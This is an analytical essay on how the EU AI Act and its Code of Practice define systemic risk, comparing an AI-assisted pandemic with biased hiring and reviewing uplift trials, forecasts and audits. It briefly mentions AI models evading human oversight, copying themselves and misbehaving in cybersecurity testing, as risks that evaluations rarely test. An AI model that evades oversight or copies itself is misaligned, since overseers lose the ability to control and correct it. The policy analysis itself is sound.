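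The drafters also relied on rules that were not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments to its digital laws, has since postponed the rules for hiring tools by 16 months. At Case B's rate, about 8,000 people would miss an interview because of the bias during that delay. Keeping discrimination on the fixed list until the high-risk rules applied would have avoided this problem.

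In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission, organisations including the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 made the more basic objection that providers must assess and mitigate every systemic risk, whatever duties other people have. The wording of Article 55 supports them, because it contains no exception for risks that another law covers. If discrimination by a model is a systemic risk, other laws can affect how much the provider needs to do about it, but they don't remove the provider's duty.

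The letter also warned that, under the third draft, independent assessors would look only at risks the company had identified. A company that left out discrimination would therefore keep it out of the independent assessment too. CDT noticed the same weakness. The company could then truthfully report that outside experts had reviewed all its systemic risks, even though nobody had looked for the bias in Case B.

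In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face criticised the third draft from the opposite direction. It accepted cyber offence as a concrete danger but wanted to move weapons, manipulation and loss of control to the other list for at least two years. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from the models of the time, and called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Its practical worry was that small developers can't show they have handled a risk properly when scientists have no agreed way to measure it.

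Under that proposal, Case A would have needed the same case-by-case judgment as Case B. The worry about small developers is reasonable, but the remedy suits Case A poorly. Models have improved a great deal since March 2025, so a finding about models from that time is weak evidence about current ones. Waiting for scientific consensus is also more dangerous when the first clear evidence might be a pandemic.

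### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" excludes

The drafters' other reason was legal. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues set out three readings of that phrase, with different effects.

The strictest reading, called the "new kind" reading here, covers only kinds of risk that exist solely in the most advanced models. It would exclude almost everything, because older models can already assist with cyberattacks, disinformation or biological weapons to some degree. Case A and Case B would both fall outside the Act's definition, along with most of the examples that legislators chose for Recital 110.

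On the "higher level" reading, the kind of risk can be old, but the most advanced models must make it significantly more probable or more severe. If the newest model raises each attacker's chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000, the yearly risk is about ten times higher, so Case A qualifies. If the older model has the same three-point gap as the newest, the newest model doesn't increase the risk in Case B, so Case B doesn't qualify, even though 6,000 people a year miss interviews.

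On the "shared capability" reading, the risk only has to come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have them too. The ability to write and judge text would be enough, so both cases would qualify.

| Reading | What the most advanced models must add | Case A: pandemic | Case B: biased hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind | A risk that no weaker model poses | Excluded | Excluded |
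| Higher level | A significantly greater risk | Included if they help attackers much more | Excluded if weaker models are equally biased |
| Shared capability | Nothing | Included | Included |

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the "shared capability" reading but conclude that "higher level" is the correct one under the current Act. They point out that the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which can rise by degrees, and that Recital 110 links systemic risk to increasing capabilities. The Act also identifies high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough to qualify. Their appeal to the Code's narrow list of capabilities is weaker, because the dispute is partly about whether the Code's drafters read the Act correctly.

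The Act's lead negotiators disagreed with the drafters. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, they told the Commission in a public letter that risks to human rights can count as systemic simply because people use a model on a large scale. The civil society letter cites the negotiators' view that such risks need no further narrowing by severity. The negotiators know what they meant, but a court would start from the adopted text, which includes the words "specific to".

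The recital's history may explain why its examples fit the definition so awkwardly. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom worked on the Act in the European Parliament, say that legislators took Recital 110 almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the G7's voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. That code covers many dangers, including harmful bias, whether or not they are specific to the newest models. The legislators seem to have combined a broad list of concerns with a narrow legal test.

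Even on the "higher level" reading, Case B has some support. CDT cites research in which larger language models were more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. If hiring bias also grew with scale, it would be a risk that the most advanced models make worse. But the evidence concerns one American dialect, and in hiring tests by Bone and colleagues, most models favoured Black applicants.

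Another argument for including Case B is based on reach. Suppose only 20 employers use an older model because it reads applications badly, while 400 use its more capable successor. With the same gap and similar numbers of applicants per employer, the successor causes 20 times as many missed interviews because it became good enough to use. A provider could reply that this would make almost any fault in a popular product systemic, and that people may choose a product for its price or marketing. The first reply is stronger because, under the Code, reach is a secondary characteristic that can't replace the link to capabilities.

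Under the "higher level" reading, Case A would also stop being a systemic risk if ten ordinary models could give the same help next year, because the newest model would no longer add much danger compared with them. Yet the dangerous help would then be available to more people. Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target" problem, in which a model can lose its classification as newer ones appear, even though its dangers haven't changed. The fixed list protects against this because signatories have to assess weapons risks regardless. A company that hasn't signed the Code has only the Act's definition to go by.

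According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, statements by DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, put the model's training below the Act's compute threshold, but the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model for other reasons, such as its number of users. If DeepSeek then signed the Code as it stood in the third draft, it could avoid assessing bias on the ground that bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. A company could therefore come under the rules because its model is widely used, yet avoid assessing the harms that result from that wide use.

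### Who decides what counts as systemic

Carey argues that the Act builds uncertainty about AI into the law instead of reducing it. In Carey's view, legislators didn't know what harm general-purpose models might do, so they used "systemic risk" as a placeholder. Companies then have to decide what the term covers, which the law was supposed to do. Carey also thinks the category gives the appearance of regulatory action while leaving open whether the risks exist and how far they extend.

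The drafters had in effect answered part of this in March 2025, when they wrote that an open list kept the Code "future-proof" and avoided fixing on too few risks at a time of great uncertainty. A closed list of six risks from 2024 might have missed risks that matter in 2030. There are also precedents for leaving the search to companies. EU food law requires food businesses to identify the hazards in their own production, and inspectors check the results.

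The comparison with food works best where inspectors already know what to look for. Every food inspector knows about salmonella, so a factory that left it out of its hazard plan would soon be in trouble. The Code does something similar for weapons by including them on a fixed list of risks that every signatory must examine. For discrimination, the company decides whether the hazard belongs in the plan, and it has a financial reason to leave it out.

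The AI Office has some ways to question a company's choice. Companies must give it an unredacted copy of the framework describing how they manage systemic risk, and they must consider anything relevant it tells them. The Code's introductory text also states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. However, these checks work only if the Office asks about discrimination.

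Carey's criticism is therefore much stronger for Case B than for Case A. The Code's drafters made it clear that signatories must assess the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, although nobody knows how probable one is. They left signatories unsure whether hiring bias counts as a systemic risk, even though an auditor can measure it to within a fraction of a percentage point.

Carey also describes a blind spot between the rules for models and those for systems. A product can spread a harm that starts in a model and still escape detailed rules, because the high-risk rules cover only certain uses. Those uses include hiring, so the rules will cover Case B from December 2027. But if a general chatbot's career advice steered members of one ethnic group towards lower-paid work, that advice probably wouldn't count as a high-risk use. Neither set of detailed rules would then require anyone to look for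 the bias unless the provider had identified it as a systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In August, the month its enforcement powers began, the Commission sent model companies formal requests for information. The requests don't settle what counts as a systemic risk. That would take guidance or a decision from the Commission, and perhaps a court ruling.

The experts who drafted the safety chapter want its duties to apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". In a statement published with the final Code, and reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they asked the Commission to issue enforcement priorities that make this limit clear. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they feared that the compute threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

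Their concern about numbers is fair, since requiring weapons tests from companies whose models are far behind the best would waste effort. But the choice of which models the rules cover is separate from the choice of which harms a covered provider must examine. The Commission could raise the compute threshold until only ten companies remained and still require all ten to test for discrimination. Enforcement priorities that adopted the drafters' wording would narrow both the models covered and the harms examined, and companies would have little reason to take the longer route in Measure 2.1 for a harm like Case B.

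Legislators did not settle the matter when they amended the Act in 2026. They postponed the hiring rules that the drafters had relied on and left the definition of systemic risk unchanged. A provider that now leaves hiring bias out of its assessment is following the Code but may be breaching Article 55, and the present wording can be read either way.

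## Whether one category distorts priorities

Companies and regulators have limited staff, money and attention, so if one category covers both pandemics and biased hiring, work on one could take resources away from the other. Critics disagree about which would get less.

### Two opposite fears

One fear is that work on catastrophes will crowd out work on discrimination. Any ranking by severity puts a pandemic above a missed job interview, and a company that works down the list may stop before it reaches bias. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on debates about extreme risks, recounts that the journal *Nature* urged its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the Distraction Argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. On this view, unlikely disasters draw talent and funding away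 from the people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups.

The opposite fear is that a long list of risks leaves too little effort for rare disasters. If the AI Office had 20 specialists, it could assign five to each of four risks but only one to each of 20, and a single specialist would struggle to check a company's evidence on biological weapons. Companies might also prefer quick, familiar tests. A firm could run a bias questionnaire overnight and report a long list of completed checks without testing whether its model helps a novice make a virus.

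Both fears assume that effort is fixed and can move from one harm to the other, but often it can't move. A virologist doesn't know how to audit hiring data, so adding discrimination to the list takes nothing from biological testing unless the money for the auditor comes out of the virologist's budget. A new duty can also make a company hire more people. Confirming either fear would require evidence that more work on one harm caused less work on the other.

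### Five thousand deaths and two million rejections

Ranking the two harms also requires a common unit. In an invented example with larger figures than Cases A and B, a model creates a 0.5% chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people, or 5,000 expected deaths a year. The same model causes two million unfair rejections a year. Which harm is larger depends on how many rejections are as bad as one death.

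| Rejections judged as bad as one death | The 5,000 expected deaths, counted in rejections | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500,000 | Unfair rejections |
| 400 | 2 million | Equal |
| 10,000 | 50 million | Pandemic |

No experiment can show how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death. A regulator could convert both harms into money, and if it valued a death at €4 million, the two harms would be equal when an unfair rejection cost €10,000 on average. But if it priced rejections by lost pay, unfairly rejecting a lawyer would count as worse than unfairly rejecting a cleaner, and few people would accept that as a principle of anti-discrimination law.

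Two people who agree on the exchange rate between deaths and rejections can still rank the harms differently. On average, 199 years out of 200 have no pandemic, and the rejections are the only harm. In the remaining year a million people die, and anyone who thinks one death outweighs two rejections will judge the pandemic worse. Someone who plans for the worst year will therefore put the pandemic first at almost any exchange rate, while someone who weighs averages will do so only above 400 rejections per death. The period also matters, since the chance of at least one such pandemic over 50 years is about 22%.

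Money can also do more good when spent on the smaller harm, so even if catastrophe comes first in every severity ranking, that doesn't show it should get the next euro. Suppose €10 million would either prevent half the unfair rejections or cut the yearly chance of the pandemic from 0.5% to 0.4%. The money would then prevent either a million rejections or 1,000 expected deaths. A regulator who counts a death as 500 rejections would judge the pandemic the larger harm, equivalent to 2.5 million rejections against two million from hiring, yet would do twice as much good by spending the money on hiring.

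### Measure 3.4 and risk matrices

Measure 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify. Numbers are optional, since signatories may express the result as a score such as "moderate", a probability distribution, or a risk matrix that combines, for example, "unlikely" with "high" impact. One of the Code's examples pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, but the Code gives no method for converting deaths or lost job interviews into euros.

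The Code has companies judge each risk against its own criteria rather than rank risks against each other, but two other provisions still lead them to compare risks. Signatories must decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, so they have to combine their separate estimates somehow. They also accept that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, so a company can give a shorter assessment to a harm it rates as low-risk.

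A risk matrix is a grid with rows for probability and columns for severity, with each cell coloured from green (low priority) to red (high). Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that it can rank risks wrongly even if everyone fills it in correctly. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and risk is probability multiplied by severity. Points of equal risk then form a downward-sloping curve. For example, 0.8 times 0.3 equals 0.3 times 0.8. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve.

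Cox's minimum requirement is that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. If a red cell shared a border with a green cell, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that border would run into both cells. A point just above the curve in the green cell would then be a larger risk than a point just below it in the red cell, which breaks the rule. Red and green cells therefore can't share a border, and a similar argument rules out red cells in the lowest-probability row and the lowest-severity column.

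Cox adds two conditions. A small increase in probability and severity must not move a risk straight from green to red, and risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the two extremes. Only one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three grid meets all the conditions. The lowest row and the leftmost column are green, the top-right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

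In such a grid, a pandemic in the lowest probability row is green no matter how many people it would kill. Biased hiring is green if the assessor enters the severity of one missed interview, but red if they treat two million rejections a year as a single, nearly certain harm. Measure 3.4 doesn't specify which to enter. A designer can avoid the all-green bottom row by using scales that start above zero and make each step ten times the last, but a single cell would still cover risks of different sizes.

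Risk matrices do worst when the rare risks are the severe ones. For example, a two-by-two grid might split probability and severity at 0.5 and be used to rate hazards whose probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.05 and severity 0.70 has a risk of 0.035 (probability times severity), and the grid rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with probability 0.35 and severity 0.40 has a risk of 0.14, but the grid rates it low. Every hazard rated medium in this example has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. A list of harms that runs from pandemics to biased hiring has the same general pattern, with the rarer harms being more severe.

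It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the problem on 12 infections that can pass through donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The rarer infections tended to be more severe. Risks within the green, low-priority cells differed by a factor of 1,000, but the real infections in higher-priority cells had larger risks than those in green cells. The matrix ranked risks wrongly only when the researchers added hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

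Their figures also show a problem with ranking by current risk. The Epstein-Barr virus scored 90 because about 90% of donors carried it, although the researchers rated its severity as low. HIV scored 0.1 because only about one donor in a million had it. No sensible blood service would cut its HIV tests in response, since the risk is probably that low because services have worked so hard to reduce it. Similarly, a low estimate for an AI-assisted pandemic might depend on safeguards that the estimate would tempt a company to cut. The Code partly deals with this by having companies compare the level of each risk with safeguards in place to its level when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

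### Does fear of catastrophe reduce concern about bias?

The best experimental evidence on crowding out concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, others read about immediate harms such as bias or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

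The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

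In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the third study, which was larger, found no such effect. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reading about extinction does not strongly distract ordinary readers from immediate harms, at least after a handful of headlines.

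Hoes and Gilardi's results are much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry more about two kinds of harm at once, but a testing team that spends time on one has less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

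*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers institutions and finds the distraction claim largely unsupported. It relies mainly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased, and that ethics organisations were still receiving funding. This counts against the claim that ethics work collapsed, but it doesn't show that ethics work got as much money as it would have otherwise, because both fields may have grown while one received most of the new money.

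The pattern is similar in academic publishing. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords, they classified 2,874 as purely on safety, 2,959 as purely on ethics and 609 as a mix of the two. The nearly equal totals suggest that safety has not crowded ethics out of these conferences. But the count excludes journals and company research, and it doesn't measure spending, which may be far lower for a paper on bias than for a laboratory study of biological risk.

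AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same group. But about half of these authors had used keywords from both fields somewhere in their work, so the separation is less complete than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller also report that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest links between the fields. The share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the split between the fields.

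A company that wanted one team to assess both catastrophic and diffuse harms would have to recruit both safety and ethics researchers, who seldom write papers together and use different methods. Safety researchers often try to make a model misbehave, while ethics researchers audit how a system treats different groups of people.

### What companies test

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names because of its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in those fields, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. This makes Fable unusable for professional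 biology research, a drawback the company has so far accepted.

Bias is much less prominent. In the summary of the June card, Anthropic wrote that the two models "perform similarly to our previous models" on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and "bias and integrity". The summary for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, has almost the same sentence. The bias tests in an earlier Anthropic card covered political bias and included the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of questions about social stereotypes.

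By contrast, companies give catastrophic dangers explicit ratings. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. OpenAI rated the biological and chemical capability of GPT-6 Astra as high but not yet critical, according to the commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. Such ratings are more informative than "similar to previous models", which would also be true of a new model if both it and its predecessor had Case B's three-point gap.

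The cards show which harms can change how a company releases a model, but they don't show that biological testing took anything away from bias testing. Anthropic has reason to emphasize biological risk, since Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and a new danger deserves more explanation than an old one that hasn't changed. The length of a passage is also a poor measure of effort or protection. Good test results don't rule out either harm. In a September revision to its alignment section, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

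In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing models. Scores ranged from 0 for no mention of a subject to 3 for a detailed evaluation. The average score for bias fell from 0.94 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.23 in the third quarter. It was still only 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter.

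The timing makes it hard to blame the Code for the decline, which must have had other causes. The steepest fall came before the first draft of November 2024, and that draft included discrimination among its six risks. The rise came in the quarter when the final Code appeared without discrimination on its mandatory list. Neither movement proves much, because each quarter covers only 11 to 22 models and a different mix of companies.

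Interviews with ten representatives of model developers suggest some reasons for the neglect of bias. One, at a for-profit company, said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Others said that bias is hard to measure out of context, or that companies worry more about offensive content because it damages their reputation. Reporting on environmental impacts also fell. Reuel and colleagues left biological testing out of their study, so they can't say whether it displaced bias testing. They document neglect of bias, which could have happened even if nobody had tested models for biological risk.

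There is better evidence that a fixed list of risks affects what outsiders measure. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public index of AI models, intended partly for people without technical training. It groups existing safety tests under the Code's four specified systemic risks, so discrimination has no category of its own. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It always selects the same four risks, but lists bias among the model tendencies to consider when choosing others. A company that filled it in without much thought would have detailed plans for four risks and none for discrimination.

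### Evidence for dilution

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, offer the most direct support for the fear of dilution. They used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six public question sets to the abilities and tendencies that the Code tells companies to consider. BBQ alone supplied 58,492 questions about bias. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

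A company that relied on these sets could produce thousands of results while learning nothing about loss of control. But the number of questions is a weak measure of effort. If each answer cost one cent, a company could run all of BBQ for about €585, whereas a single laboratory trial with novices could take months. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to test whether a model can copy itself, so one would expect few on that subject. The collection also left out SecureBio's biology tests, which Prandi and colleagues found both OpenAI and Anthropic had used.

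Dilution is less of a concern at large companies, because bias questions cost little and these companies spend tens of millions of euros or more to train a model. A more realistic hiring test is also within reach, since Bone and colleagues, a team of three, ran one on ten models. Dilution is more serious at the AI Office, which has to review the evidence from every company. Senior managers' time is also scarce, and they may read a report on 20 risks less carefully than a report on four.

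### The same legal force

Supporters of a single category can reply that it protects people from diffuse harm. Article 55 doesn't grade systemic risks, so a provider that ignored systemic discrimination could face the same maximum fine as one that ignored biological weapons. It may also be easier to pass a law against systemic risk than a separate law against biased models. One developer Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that companies often run evaluations only if these help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". If that is typical, removing discrimination from the category would remove one of the few reasons companies have to test for it.

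The reply is right about the Act but less persuasive about its application. The legal force applies only if the discrimination is deemed systemic, and the company makes that decision because the drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list. Even when a company includes it, the company can use a low severity rating to justify a brief assessment under the principle of proportionate scrutiny. The same maximum fine applies in Case B, but applicants have little assurance that anyone will look for the bias.

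Whether a separate category would be better for the applicants depends on what it contained. A duty to compare interview rates, with its own deadline and penalties, would help them more than a place on a list that a company can rank. But legislators may never write such a duty, and they have already postponed the rules for hiring tools. Until those rules apply, taking discrimination out of the systemic risk category would leave the applicants with even less protection under the Act.

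A minimum standard for each harm would deal with much of the problem without splitting the category. The rules could require every provider to run basic tests for biological misuse and for bias in common uses such as hiring, whatever its severity estimates. Providers would then use those estimates only to decide where to put additional effort. Food inspectors similarly check a kitchen for both bacteria and undeclared allergens without first weighing one risk against the other.

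## What evidence can show, and what level of risk is acceptable

A company that decides where to put its effort by estimating probability and severity needs evidence for both. The evidence for the pandemic in Case A has to be indirect, but employers already have the evidence for Case B in their records.

### Tests, trials and forecasts for the pandemic

The easiest evidence to gather about Case A is a knowledge test, in which testers compare a model's score on difficult questions with specialists' scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best models scored up to 60% higher than people with doctorates on open-ended questions. Such a score shows what a model can explain, but not whether a beginner could use the explanation.

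Uplift trials try to measure how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools already available. They give the same tasks to two groups, one with AI models and the internet and the other with the internet alone. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory experiment. At that ratio, someone with a 10% chance of success with the internet alone would have about a 34% chance with AI.

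In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the beginners weren't getting the most out of them.

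Laboratory work gave a much weaker result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that model the skills needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

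So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could hardly detect a difference, and it therefore can't rule out that AI helps. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of showing it. People with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI hinders beginners, to 2.62 times.

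The result is also becoming outdated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, so even a fast laboratory trial describes a model that companies may already have replaced.

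None of these results is a yearly probability. Calculating one requires estimating how many people would attack and how often they would succeed, and Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far current tests are from such an estimate. Another way to get a probability is to ask experts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at fixing problems in experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's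 o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Their median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would succeed, about five times the real figure, and the virologists were furthest off. When the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A regulator could therefore quote 1.5% or 0.2%, each the median of a panel that included biosecurity experts. Individual estimates varied far more. Before the results, the middle half of these forecasters ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

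A scenario model instead multiplies separate estimates, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI gave another 10% of science graduates the ability to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. It puts the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Critics can challenge each number in the model, which they can't do with an expert's overall impression. But the model covers only the routes its author thought of, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) repeats a warning that regulators will struggle to anticipate every plausible path to an extreme harm.

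*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put catastrophic and diffuse harms on a single scale. In a three-round survey, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to have a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, and gave 18 of them more than 10%. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, they still gave more than 10% to five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks as well as inequality and unemployment.

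A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. If those two thresholds are equally bad, a death is worth $100,000. The scenario model equates its 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to more than $8 trillion, and far fewer economic harms would reach that level. The two kinds of harm can therefore be put on a common scale, but an unnoticed choice about the value of a life can determine which risks rank highest.

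Companies also see how people use their models. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. Such cases are the most direct evidence that the danger in Case A isn't purely hypothetical, but they can't show how many such users the monitoring missed.

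### What ten quiet years would show

No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were 0.5% a year, the chance of ten years without one would still be 0.995 to the tenth power, or about 95%.

Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.5% or 0.01%. After ten years without one, her confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 49%. Ruling out a 0.5% yearly risk at the usual 5% significance level would take about 600 years without a catastrophe, and the AI models would change many times before then.

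A clean record is decent evidence against the highest risk estimates. If the yearly chance were 20%, ten years with a clean record would happen only about one time in ten. But the record is almost useless for choosing between yearly chances of 0.2% and 1.5%.

### Auditing a hiring model

The applicants' silence in Case B is also weak evidence, but here an auditor can check directly. In a paired-application audit, the auditor submits the same application twice, changing only a detail such as the name, and counts how often the answers differ. Researchers first used the method on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names got a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with typically Black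 names.

Language models make such audits cheap, but their results conflict. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, matched more than 500 résumés with more than 500 job descriptions, using three models that score how similar two texts are. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in only 11.1%. These percentages measure how often a gap appeared, not how wide it was.

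Other audits point the other way. Gaebler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, altered real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district and found, as Bone and colleagues did, that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. Women scored higher than similar men, while Black men scored lower than similar white men. The differences in the chance of being hired were one to three percentage points, about the size of the gap in Case B.

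The studies most likely conflict because they tested different kinds of model on different tasks. Scoring the similarity of two texts isn't the same as judging a candidate, and chat models have had extra training that may remove or reverse a bias. The audits also rely mainly on American names and racial categories, so they provide little evidence about how a model would treat, for instance, a Roma applicant in Slovakia. To find out whether Case B is happening, an auditor has to test the tool that the employers actually use, for the groups that apply to them.

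Because the two applications in a paired audit are identical apart from the name, the audit also can't detect a model that marks down gaps in employment, even if one group has many more of them. Outcome statistics can detect this because they compare the rates at which real members of each group get through, but they can't show whether the difference is justified. For example, pymetrics recommended Black applicants less often than white ones, but that alone doesn't show whether its games measured anything the jobs required. An auditor needs both methods, as well as an argument about whether the criteria are justified.

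Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows much of this. It requires state-of-the-art tests that suit the risk, such as question sets, adversarial testing and human uplift studies. Under an appendix, testers must draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and must match the way products are likely to use the model. The attacker requirement matters more in Case A and the product requirement in Case B, where a provider that tested only a plain chatbot could miss a bias that appears when the model ranks applications.

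Outcome statistics don't exist before release, so they would have to come from monitoring afterwards. The Code's suggestions for monitoring include feedback from end users, who in Case B are the employers. They also include talks with affected people, but the applicants don't know they are affected.

### How many applicants it takes

Even a measurable gap can be hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose a model passes 50% of one group and 48% of another. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, can calculate the number of applicants needed in each group:

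n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ 0.02²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by chance. The formula gives about 9,800 people in each group. Because the last term is the square of the gap, the auditor needs four times as many people to detect a gap half as large.

| Pass rates in the two groups | Applicants needed per group | Employers needed, with 400 applicants from each group |
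|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 4 |
| 30% and 27% (Case B) | 3,550 | 9 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 | 25 |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 | 98 |

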